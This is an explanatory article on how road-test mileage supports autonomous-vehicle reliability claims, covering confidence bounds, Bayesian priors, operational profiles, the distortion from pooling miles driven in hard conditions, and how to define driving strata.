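# Road testing autonomous vehicles more in hard conditions, and what it does to reliability claims

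## What does a reliability claim from road testing mean?

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck that can steer, brake and accelerate without a human driver, at least on some roads and in some weather. Developers test these vehicles on public roads, at first with a trained safety driver who can take over, and count the miles driven and the problems that occur. A reliability claim is a prediction that, when customers use the vehicle as expected, a certain kind of failure will occur no more than a stated number of times per mile.

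Deriving the reliability claim from the count requires a statistical argument that can be written in one line of algebra. Engineers applied it to nuclear plants and airliners before they applied it to cars.

### The failure rate, and what counts as a failure

The failure rate per mile is the chance of a failure in a given mile of driving. A tester who sees x failures in n miles estimates the rate as x/n. Serious failures are rare, so people usually quote the rate per million or per 100 million miles.

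A reliability figure means little unless we know which failures it counts. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, sets out the human rates that developers would have to match. In 2013, all US driving led to 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the crash rate was about 174 times the death rate. Many crashes also go unreported, and correcting for them raises the rates to about 103 injuries and 382 crashes. Rates for driverless cars differ just as widely by severity. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million driverless miles, and about 0.01 with a serious injury or a death.

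A reliability claim also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to national figures that Waymo cites, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles in 2022. A test fleet logs every crash involving one of its vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as the average driver would seem to crash nearly twice as often.

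A reliability claim also depends on whether "failure" includes crashes that the vehicle didn't cause. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist, who died, and its driver fled. This is a failure if the term covers any death in a crash involving the vehicle, but probably not if it covers only deaths that the vehicle caused, which somebody has to judge. The national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a comparison with it needs the wider definition. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warns that companies have an incentive to choose the baseline that makes them look best, for example by counting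 only the crashes for which their vehicle bears most of the blame.

### The same small chance in every mile

The usual model, called a Bernoulli process, assumes that each mile has the same small probability q of failure, independent of every other mile. The related Poisson model lets failures occur at any point along the road and gives the probability of each possible number of failures in N miles, with an average of qN. When q is tiny, the two models give practically the same results. The probability of no failure in N miles is (1 − q)^N under the Bernoulli model and e^(−qN) under the Poisson model. For a one-in-a-million failure rate over a million miles, both come to 36.8%. Waymo uses the Poisson model for the error bars on its published crash rates.

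The Bernoulli model assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that failures are independent, and neither is strictly true. A wet mile at night is riskier than a dry one at noon, and if the software misreads a certain junction, every car in the fleet may misread it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, concede this but still find the model an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Vehicles also change during the test, because developers keep updating the software. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, may largely determine the overall failure rate, and that this part can stay the same while the learned parts change. Whether this holds depends on the design, and a developer would have to show that it does. Koopman is stricter, arguing that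 every software update, and every change in where the vehicle drives, potentially invalidates the evidence from earlier miles.

In the same exchange, Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a reply from Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, and one of Zhao's co-authors. Strigini accepts that it is normally wrong to assume that the vehicle and its use stay the same, but he thinks the calculation is still worth doing. He reasons that a claim that fails even when every past mile counts in full will also fail under more realistic assumptions.

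### What a run of clean miles can show

Suppose a fleet drives N miles with no failure at all. A perfect vehicle would do this, and so might a mediocre one with some luck. The tester therefore looks for the failure rate at which such luck becomes implausible. Choose a small probability α, say 5%, and find the q for which a clean record has exactly that chance:

(1 − q)^N = α

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − q) = ln α. For very small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, and so

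q ≈ ln(1/α) / N

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or 2.996, so after N failure-free miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/N per mile. A million failure-free miles give a bound of 3 failures per million miles. To halve the bound, the fleet must drive twice as many miles without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The answer is about 275 million miles, which is 2.996 divided by the human rate per mile, 0.0000000109. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

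A fleet needs the fewest miles to support a reliability claim when it has a clean record. It must drive farther to estimate its failure rate to within 20%, or to have an 80% chance of proving that it is better than human drivers if it really is 20% better.

| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles (2013) | Miles with no failure, to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate that rate within 20% | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
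|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

They concluded from the top row that developers could not prove safety by test driving before putting vehicles on sale. That was a fair conclusion in 2016, but it depended on the assumed fleet of 100 cars. Jones points out that 100,000 cars, each driving one hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Fleets have since become much larger, and Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026.

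That figure is very close to 275 million, but 275 million miles is not enough under the wider definition of failure. By that definition the record includes at least one death, the one in Tempe, so the clean-record formula does not apply. The tester must instead find the failure rate that gives a 5% chance of one failure or fewer, which changes 3/N to roughly 4.7/N. To match 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs about 435 million miles. Waymo itself says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

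The human death rate also changes over time. TRIP's *Addressing America’s Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.15 deaths per 100 million miles for 2015, 1.38 for 2021 and 1.10 for 2025. *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026. A lower human rate requires a longer test, so the formula calls for about 217 million miles without a death at the 2021 rate and 294 million at the latest one.

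A stricter standard of proof also requires more miles, so a bound quoted without its confidence level is nearly useless. The RAND example needs about 420 million miles at 99% confidence but only 64 million at 50%, a level that Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes accepts for components.

### What "95% confidence" means

If a fleet has driven 275 million miles with no deaths, we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. This means that if the true rate were 1.09 or higher, a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. The 95% describes the test, specifically how hard it is for a bad vehicle to pass.

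The 95% refers to the procedure for calculating the bound. Testers who calculate such bounds repeatedly, on fresh data each time, will get one that covers the true rate in at least 95% of cases. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1.09. In classical statistics the true rate is a fixed, unknown number, and once the data are in, the bound either lies above it or does not. Even careful publishers get this wrong. Waymo explains statistical significance as "we are 95% confident the result is not due to chance", which sounds like a probability about the vehicle. The 5% is the chance of so large a difference arising if the vehicle and humans were equally good.

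An upper bound is also not an estimate of the rate. A fleet that has driven one million miles without a death has an upper bound of 300 deaths per 100 million miles, hundreds of times the human rate. The bound is this high because the fleet has driven too few miles to establish a lower one, so it isn't evidence that the vehicle is dangerous.

Calculating the probability that a vehicle is safe requires Bayesian inference, which uses the test results to update a probability held before the test (the prior) into a new one (the posterior). The posterior can depend heavily on the prior, as an invented example shows. Suppose a vehicle is either as deadly as human drivers, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or ten times safer. The deadlier version has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and the safer version about 74%. After the same 275 million miles without a death, an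 assessor who had thought the two equally likely should be 94% sure that the vehicle is the safer version. A sceptic who had given that version a 10% chance should be only 62% sure, and an optimist who had given it 90% should be 99% sure.

The difficulty is justifying the prior. Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors often choose a complete prior distribution for mathematical convenience, which brings in beliefs they could not defend. This may do no harm when the data include many failures, because the data then outweigh the prior, but when there are no failures the conclusion can depend heavily on the prior. Their remedy is conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes the few prior beliefs an assessor can justify and reports the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them. Strigini gives an example of the same problem in aviation, from work with Bev Littlewood published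 in 1993. For a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per hour, the flying done before certification added almost nothing to people's initial confidence.

### Whose miles?

The discussion so far has treated all miles alike. Consider a family that drives 100 miles a week, 90 of them in the dry and 10 in rain, and never goes out in snow. They buy a car designed to drive itself in dry weather and in rain, but not in snow. Dry and wet roads make up the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to drive itself. Each of the two is a stratum, one of the groups into which an analyst sorts the miles so that every mile belongs to exactly one. The family's split of 90% dry and 10% wet is the operational profile, the share of expected use in each stratum. The maker has driven half the test miles in rain to learn about wet roads, so the test profile is 50% dry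 and 50% wet.

An operational design domain (ODD) lists driving conditions but not the share of driving done in each, so two owners of the same car can have quite different operational profiles under the same ODD.

Now go back to the clean record. Wet and dry miles have different failure rates, q_wet and q_dry, and the maker has driven n_wet and n_dry miles without a failure. The chance of that is

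e^−(n_wet × q_wet + n_dry × q_dry)

The sum in the exponent equals the total mileage N times a weighted average of the two rates, where the weights are the shares of *test* miles driven in each condition. The bound of 3/N therefore applies to that average, which here weights wet and dry equally. The family cares about a different average, weighted nine parts dry to one part wet. The two averages are certain to be equal only if the test profile and the operational profile are the same.

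The formula implicitly assumes that testers have driven each kind of mile in the same proportion as in expected use. When this holds, it also resolves much of the apparent problem with the lottery model. Miles can differ in risk, but if the tester draws each one at random in the proportions of expected use, its chance of failure before the draw is the average that customers will face, so a single q is enough.

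Safety engineers in other industries write down the assumption that test conditions match operating conditions. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) study nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something goes wrong. They measure reliability per demand, an event to which the system must respond, rather than per mile as for cars. They report the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches to the failure-free calculation for systems that rarely face such demands. The first is that the distribution of test cases equals the distribution of demands in operation. The others are that the tests are independent, that testers have an adequate way to detect any failure, that there are more than 100 tests, and that none of them fail.

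A reactor protection system can meet most of this. It normally resets after each shutdown, so its software begins every test from the same state. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and start again from zero. The system at Sizewell B, a British power station, went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand demands. Matching the operational profile is harder, because engineers have to test each kind of demand in proportion to how often it will occur. Bishop and Povyakalo write that engineers cannot use the standard bound when the test profile differs from the operational one.

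Kalra and Paddock's calculation depends on the same condition, though they do not list it. They compared autonomous vehicles with all US driving because they were considering vehicles that could drive anywhere a human can, and they noted that a vehicle limited to certain places or conditions would need a different human benchmark. Their 275 million miles are therefore miles of average US driving, including freeways, farm roads and snow. The same distance driven in a few warm cities would bound the death rate for those cities' streets, in the proportions the fleet happened to drive them.

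## Why test more in hard conditions, and what goes wrong if the miles are simply added up?

Developers drive test miles to find faults they can fix, which software engineers call debug testing, and to measure how often the vehicle fails, which they call acceptance testing. An engineer looking for faults can test in whatever conditions seem most likely to expose them, but one measuring reliability has to match the operational profile, the mix of conditions the vehicle will meet in use, or correct for the difference afterwards.

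Problems start when people take miles that developers drove to find faults and read them as a measurement.

### Why developers seek out difficult driving

A fault shows up only when the car meets a situation that triggers it, and many such situations are rare on quiet roads. In October 2017, Cruise, a now-defunct robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), argued for testing in San Francisco on these grounds. According to Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told reporters that meeting difficult situations more often gave engineers more examples to work on, so they could improve the software faster. Vogt supported this with counts from Cruise's two test areas, and GM's *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report* has a fuller list.

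| Events per 1,000 autonomous miles | San Francisco | Phoenix suburbs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1,462 | 919 | 1.6 |
| Lane change | 772 | 143 | 5.4 |
| Construction blocking the lane | 184 | 10 | 19.1 |
| Passing in the opposing lane | 422 | 17 | 24.3 |
| Navigating construction | 152 | 4 | 39.4 |
| Emergency vehicle | 270 | 6 | 46.6 |

A car in the Phoenix suburbs would have to drive nearly 47,000 miles to meet as many emergency vehicles as a car in San Francisco met in 1,000 miles. Whenever a safety driver took over, the car logged it. GM engineers used these logs to decide whether to change the software, tried each change in simulation, and then tested it on the road again.

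Snow is a more recent case. Robotaxi companies have mostly worked in snow-free cities, as Gizmodo notes, so they have to travel to test in it. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles of snowy driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. A few months earlier, Waymo had said its system was not yet validated for driverless operation in snow, according to The Denver Gazette (2025). Snow therefore made up little or none of its driverless service, and practically every snowy test mile was oversampling. Waiting for snow to fall where the cars already operate is unreliable. After Waymo arrived in Denver, the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, as Westword reported.

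Operators also widen the gap between testing and use when they keep their vehicles off the road in bad weather. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company temporarily stopped service in November 2026 after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reported that it suspended rides across the Bay Area the following week, before storms forecast for Thanksgiving. Because of such pauses, customers' miles include less bad weather than the local climate would suggest.

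### Does hard testing find the faults that matter?

Testing in hard conditions usually turns up more faults per mile, but the vehicle's reliability in use depends on which faults they are. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explore this with a small model, adapted from earlier work on software, that compares two ways of allocating the same number of tests. In mile-based testing, the car meets situations as often as it would in expected use. In scenario-based testing, engineers sort situations into kinds, such as a cyclist cutting in or a car ahead braking hard, and test each kind deliberately on public roads, on a closed course or in a simulator.

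The model vehicle has a single fault, which makes it fail in a fraction q of the situations that occur in use. If a test exposes the fault, the engineers remove it completely and add no new one. A run of t mile-based tests misses the fault with probability (1 − q)^t, so the failure probability to expect afterwards is

q × (1 − q)^t

In scenario-based testing, the engineers run t₁ tests of the first kind, each with a chance d₁ of exposing the fault, t₂ tests of the second kind, and so on. The failure probability to expect afterwards is

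q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × …

Which of these is smaller depends on where the fault lies. A flaw in perception might show up equally often in every kind of situation. Scenario-based testing then wins only if the engineers' chosen tests expose the flaw more often than ordinary driving does. Other faults appear in just one kind of situation. If the engineers split their tests equally among n kinds, and the tests of each kind are typical of it, scenario-based testing wins when the faulty kind makes up much less than 1/n of use. When that kind makes up much more than 1/n, mile-based testing wins. (The paper's last sentence on this case names the wrong winner, but its algebra is clear.)

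Suppose a fault causes failure in one situation in 10,000, and 10,000 tests are run. Mile-based testing has a 37% chance of missing the fault, whatever kind of situation it appears in. Now suppose the tests are instead split equally among ten kinds of situation, with 1,000 tests of each. If the fault appears only in snow, and snow makes up 1% of use, one snowy situation in 100 triggers it, and the chance that all 1,000 snow tests miss it is about 1 in 23,000. But if the fault appears only in an everyday kind of situation that makes up half of all use, one such situation in 5,000 triggers it, and the 1,000 tests of that kind have an 82% chance of missing it.

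Stratified road testing works the same way, because the car drives ordinary miles within each stratum and the tester decides only how many. A developer who moves miles from easy streets to snow is more likely to find the snow faults and less likely to find the everyday ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Their model, which assumes one fault and perfect repairs, is enough to refute a general rule, but developers can't use it to decide how to test a real vehicle.

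They also point out that some faults cause failures far more often than others. Edward Adams of IBM analysed the faults that customers reported in the company's large software systems in the late 1970s. Zhao and colleagues, and Littlewood (2005) in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, report that over 60% were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood adds that the systems contained many thousands of these faults and were still acceptably reliable. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, cites Adams's 1984 paper and says that one third of the reports were about such rare faults. Even at the lower figure, engineers could fix many of these rare faults and hardly change the failure rate.

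A count of faults found is therefore a poor guide to reliability. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system, where almost all the faults that engineers found before release were in modules that then showed almost none in use. Fenton and Neil suggest that the engineers had tested those modules thoroughly, but Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort to check this.

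For cars, though, a rare fault can matter a great deal if it kills. If a robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, a fault that causes a death once in 5,000 years of driving causes one death per 250 million miles. Three such faults would cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, more than the 1.09 for American drivers in 2013. Developers have good reason to look for these faults, and ordinary driving is a slow way to find those that only snow or a fire engine triggers.

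### What happens when the miles are added up

Consider an invented vehicle that crashes 25 times per million miles in hard conditions and once per million miles in easy ones. Its customers will do 10% of their driving in hard conditions and 90% in easy ones. In expected use it will crash

0.10 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 3.4 times per million miles

To find faults, the developer drives a million test miles in hard conditions and a million in easy ones. If crashes match expectations exactly, there are 25 in the hard miles and 1 in the easy miles. Dividing the 26 crashes by the 2 million miles gives a pooled rate of 13 per million, nearly four times the rate customers will experience.

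The pooled rate of 13 crashes per million miles is a correct estimate for people who do half their driving in hard conditions, but this vehicle's customers do not. More test miles don't correct this. With 26 crashes in 2 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate runs from about 8.5 to 19 per million. With a hundred times as many miles and crashes, it narrows to between 12.5 and 13.5, so the developer becomes more certain of a rate that doesn't apply to the customers.

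The pooled rate also changes whenever the test profile does. If the developer cuts the hard share of test miles from 50% to 20%, the pooled rate falls from 13 to 5.8 with no change to the vehicle. Comparing companies by pooled rate can therefore make the worse vehicle look safer. A rival's vehicle might crash 20% less often in both conditions, at 20 and 0.8 crashes per million miles. If the rival drives half its test miles in each condition, its pooled rate is 10.4. The original vehicle, tested in the proportions of expected use, has a pooled rate of 3.4 and looks three times safer, although it is worse in both conditions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

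In the year to November 2017, Waymo reported 0.18 disengagements (handovers from the automated system to the safety driver) per 1,000 miles in California, and GM reported 0.8, according to Claims Journal (2018). GM was testing in dense San Francisco traffic, while Waymo did much of its California testing near its offices in suburban Mountain View. GM's rate was 4.4 times Waymo's, a smaller ratio than most of those in GM's comparison of San Francisco with suburban Phoenix. The difference may reflect the software, the streets or both, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

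The remedy is to calculate separate crash rates for hard and other conditions, then weight each rate by the share of expected use in those conditions. This requires the developer to have recorded miles and crashes separately for each.

### Is the pooled rate at least pessimistic?

A common reply is that adding up the miles at least errs on the safe side. If a vehicle that will crash 3.4 times per million miles appears to crash 13 times, nobody will trust it too much. To test this reply, subtract the rate in expected use from the pooled rate. With two strata, the difference is

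(hard share of test miles − hard share of use) × (hard crash rate − easy crash rate)

In the example, this is (0.5 − 0.1) × (25 − 1) = 9.6, the gap between 13 and 3.4. Oversampling hard conditions makes the first bracket positive. The pooled rate is then too high only if the second bracket is also positive, meaning the vehicle crashes more often in the conditions its developer calls hard.

If the vehicle crashes 5 times per million miles in easy conditions but only 2 times in hard ones, its crash rate in expected use will be 0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 5 = 4.7 per million miles. The half-and-half test gives a pooled rate of 3.5, which makes the vehicle look about a quarter safer than it is, even though the developer has tested far more in hard conditions than customers will drive in them.

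This could happen, for example, if people judge difficulty by human standards. Freeways seem simple because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, but in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three of the cars drove into a construction closure on US 101, and that a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and had recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new incidents show that a stratum that seems easy can contain problems that earlier testing and a recall had not removed. They aren't evidence that Waymo's cars crash more on freeways than on city streets, since the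 company said that the latest encounters on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

Fixing faults can also be enough to make hard conditions safer than easy ones. Engineers find most faults where they test most, and they fix the ones they find. A vehicle might start with 25 crashes per million miles in hard conditions and 5 in easy ones. Years of work on the hard conditions could cut their rate to 2, while the rate in easy conditions stayed at 5 because nobody was looking for faults there. Fenton and Neil suspected this pattern in the commercial software they studied, where the parts with the most known faults before release were the most reliable in use. Engineers therefore have less reason to assume that hard conditions are still the more dangerous ones after finding and fixing many faults there.

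You can't detect this from the pooled rate alone. If half the test miles are hard and the pooled rate is 3.5 per million miles, the rates in easy and hard conditions could be any pair that adds up to 7. If 10% of the miles in expected use are hard, the rate there could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.3 per million miles.

Overstating the crash rate can still mislead people later. If the developer of the original vehicle reports 13 crashes per million miles from testing and then 3.4 from customer service, the crash rate will seem to have fallen by almost three quarters even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

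Whether a stratum is oversampled also depends on who will use the vehicle. If Waymo had added its snowy miles to the more than 100 million driverless miles it had at the time, snow would have made up less than 0.1% of the total. That would oversample snow for a fleet that never carries passengers in it, but heavily undersample it for a fleet in a city where 10% of driving is snowy. With the crash rates from the original example, and snow as the hard condition, the pooled rate would be just over 1 crash per million miles, while the rate in that city would be 3.4.

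### The risk to other people on the road

Hard test miles on public roads also put other people at risk. In the original example, 2 million test miles split evenly lead to 26 crashes, while the same distance driven in the proportions of expected use would lead to about 7. Finding faults faster therefore means about 19 more crashes, some of which will involve pedestrians, cyclists and drivers who never agreed to take part. The Conversation notes that American states encouraged such experiments by dropping regulatory barriers, and that cities and their residents had little say.

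Crash counts leave out some of the harm. San Francisco fire department memos record at least 68 times when self-driving cars interfered with emergency crews or disconcerted them, according to Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?*. The City and County of San Francisco's *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023) describes Cruise cars that stopped in the way of emergency responders and transit vehicles, or failed to give way to them. The city accepted that Cruise had driven too few driverless miles for a meaningful comparison of crash rates with human drivers, but argued that safety involves more than severe crashes. Mission Local (2023) reported that Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet that year at the request of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

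Developers can answer that finding a fault early, while a trained person is ready to take over, keeps it from hurting anyone later. GM put two trained people in each test car, one of them in the driver's seat. A good safety driver should prevent some of those 19 extra crashes, and each repair makes all later driving safer. Suppose the extra hard miles lead to repairs that cut the crash rate in hard conditions from 25 to 20 per million miles, and that testing in the same mix of conditions as customer use would have missed these faults. Since 10% of use is in hard conditions, customers have 0.5 fewer crashes per million miles overall, which offsets the 19 extra crashes after about 38 million miles of service. Waymo's fleet had driven seven times that distance by mid-2026.

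This argument works well for supervised testing by a company that will go on to run a large fleet. It is much weaker for driverless miles, because nobody is in the driver's seat to step in. Cruise drove nearly all of its first million driverless miles in San Francisco, and it closed before safer service later on could make up for much of the added risk. Even when such testing reduces harm overall, a cyclist hit during a test in San Francisco does not benefit from a safer ride in Phoenix.

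Developers can spare the public some of this risk by moving the most dangerous tests off public roads. Waymo uses closed courses to teach its cars to handle a loss of traction on ice, and simulation for rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Simulation results depend on how closely the simulator matches the road. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to check this. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (about 2.3%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points. These numbers give only 83%, so the simulator fails. The check works best for frequent events. Crashes are so much rarer than near misses that a few hundred road scenarios will usually contain none. If the simulator also produces none, it may match the road, or it may leave out dangers that the road scenarios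 also happened not to include.

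## How are hard conditions defined, and how is their share of expected use measured?

To correct for oversampling, an analyst needs a list of strata and the share of expected use that falls in each. Both involve judgement, and a mistake in either distorts the claimed crash rate.

### What makes a usable set of strata

Strata must not overlap. If an analyst uses "rain" and "night" as strata, a mile driven on a rainy night counts toward both, and the shares can add up to more than 100%. The strata must also cover the whole ODD. If a car is designed to drive in fog but no stratum includes fog, the analyst has in effect given fog a share of zero.

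Analysts must also be able to sort miles using only the data the vehicle records. "Heavy traffic" needs a measurable definition, such as more than ten vehicles within 50 metres, and the same definition has to work for both test miles and customers' miles. Software can do the sorting. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) combines checks for individual features of a recorded drive into a tree that sorts driving into classes, though its evaluation used only simulated city driving.

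Analysts should fix the strata before they see any results, because someone who can try many splits after the test will probably find one that lowers the estimated crash rate. Take the invented vehicle from before, with 25 crashes in a million hard test miles and 1 in a million easy ones. Suppose the analyst notices that 10 of the hard crashes happened in just 50,000 miles of wet roadworks. The analyst then makes wet roadworks a separate stratum and guesses that it accounts for 0.1% of use. The crash rate in expected use drops from 3.4 to about 2.7 per million miles. The drop comes entirely from the guess, since the rate would stay at 3.4 with a share of 0.5%, which would make wet roadworks the same proportion of hard driving in expected use as in the test.

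Finally, risk should be fairly even within a stratum. If all wet miles were equally risky, it wouldn't matter which ones the testers drove. Real strata only approximate this, because rain, light and traffic vary continuously and someone has to choose the cut-offs. Zhao and colleagues list arbitrary cut-offs as one of the problems that limit the credibility of scenario-based testing.

### Hard for whom?

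Human crash rates are the obvious measure of difficulty because police have recorded crashes for decades. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston. Across the 50 largest American urban areas, the fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways.

Even for human drivers, the ranking depends on which failure we count. Of the five areas for which Waymo publishes human benchmarks, San Francisco has the highest rate of injury crashes but the third-highest rate of crashes in which an airbag deploys, behind Atlanta and Austin.

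The ranking of cities by difficulty can change again when software is driving. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so San Francisco looks 2.7 times as hard. Waymo's cars have 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles. Waymo had fewer than 60 crashes in each city, so its higher rate in Los Angeles could be due to chance. But chance could not plausibly have produced these rates if the difference between the cities were as large for Waymo as it is for human drivers.

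People crash more late at night partly because they are tired or drunk. Software is never either, but it shares the road with people who are. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, helps explain the smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Other people's driving therefore accounts for some of what remains hard for the software.

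Other conditions may be harder for software than for people. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared accidents in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles had about a third of human drivers' odds of an accident in rain, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and about twice the odds when turning. I would not build strata on these numbers alone, because the dawn and dusk result depends heavily on the matching. In the raw data, which also include cars with only driver assistance, dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of the automated vehicles' accidents and 4.9% of the human drivers'. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang does not try to reconcile the two turning results,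 since one study compares odds within matched circumstances and the other compares the mix of crash types.

Developers can also use traffic density, which is easy to log and shows how many chances for conflict a mile contains, but not how well the vehicle handles each one. Experts can identify dangerous conditions before any data exist. In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), experts worked directly from a vehicle's ODD and its possible malfunctions, and identified hazards in 14 distinct operating situations. But experts are also human drivers, and may share other drivers' ideas about which roads are easy.

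The vehicle's own errors are the most direct measure of how hard conditions are, and minor errors are far more common than crashes. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, against 201 collisions. At about 800 stops per collision, a developer could learn quickly where the software struggles. But a car requests help only when its software detects a problem, and it may drive into a closed lane without detecting one. A developer who uses errors to define the strata should take them from earlier driving, so that the test results don't influence the strata.

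The weighted crash rate is the sum of each stratum's crash rate multiplied by its share of expected use. Labeling the wrong stratum hard does not by itself bias this rate, because the calculation doesn't use the labels. It does lead developers to drive test miles where they learn little, and it can leave too few miles in the stratum that is actually dangerous.

### The cost of detail

Finer strata make the risk within each more even, but they multiply quickly. Five cities, three road types, two light levels, three kinds of weather and two traffic levels make

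5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 180 strata

If testers spread the running example's 2 million test miles evenly, each of these cells would get about 11,000 miles. Even at 25 crashes per million miles, the average cell would have about 0.3 crashes, so most would have none. Real miles are also spread unevenly. If snow accounts for 1% of the test miles, its 20,000 miles are split among 60 cells, which leaves about 330 miles per cell on average.

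National crash records also contain few cases at this level of detail. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) analyses 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles, of which only 54 happened in rain, an average of less than one for each of the 60 rain cells in this scheme. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) divides a simple two-dimensional example into 62,500 cells and warns that estimating each cell's share of use may take a large amount of operational data.

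The usual answer is to merge cells, but this hides differences between them and can repeat the pooled rate's error within a single stratum. Suppose a "rain" stratum combines light rain, in which the vehicle crashes 15 times per million miles, with heavy rain, in which it crashes 35 times. Testers who drive equal distances in each will find 25 crashes per million miles. But if 90% of customers' rainy miles are in light rain, their rate in rain is 17. If rain makes up 10% of use and the vehicle crashes once per million miles in the dry, the developer would report an overall rate of 3.4 crashes per million miles instead of the correct 2.6.

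Merging cells does no harm if they have similar risks, or if test miles are split among them in the same proportions as expected use. An analyst can check the proportions from mileage alone. Comparing the risks requires crash data, which small cells lack, so the decision to merge usually depends on judgement or on more frequent events such as hard braking.

### Where the shares come from

A robotaxi operator has the best data on expected use, because its ride logs record where and when each car drove. But those logs cover only past customers' rides, so they are less useful when the service is about to change.

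Makers of privately owned cars have to find out how their buyers drive. They traditionally used surveys to design one test route for a customer at a chosen percentile. *On Determining Road Profiles for Vehicle Level Reliability Growth Testing* (Guo and Dronzkowski, 2016) instead sorts customers into several groups and gives each its own road profile. Data recorded by customers' cars (telematics) or by volunteers' cars in a research study are more detailed than surveys, but the drivers may not be representative. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) reweights data from one large American study because the study's participants differed from the national population.

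Public traffic counts cover all drivers, but only in broad categories. Teoh and colleagues could split the federal mileage figures by urban area and type of road, but not by time of day or type of vehicle. Weather records show when and where it rained, but analysts have to combine them with hourly traffic data to estimate the share of miles driven in rain. Rain in 10% of hours does not mean rain on 10% of miles, because people may stay home in a storm and robotaxi companies sometimes suspend service.

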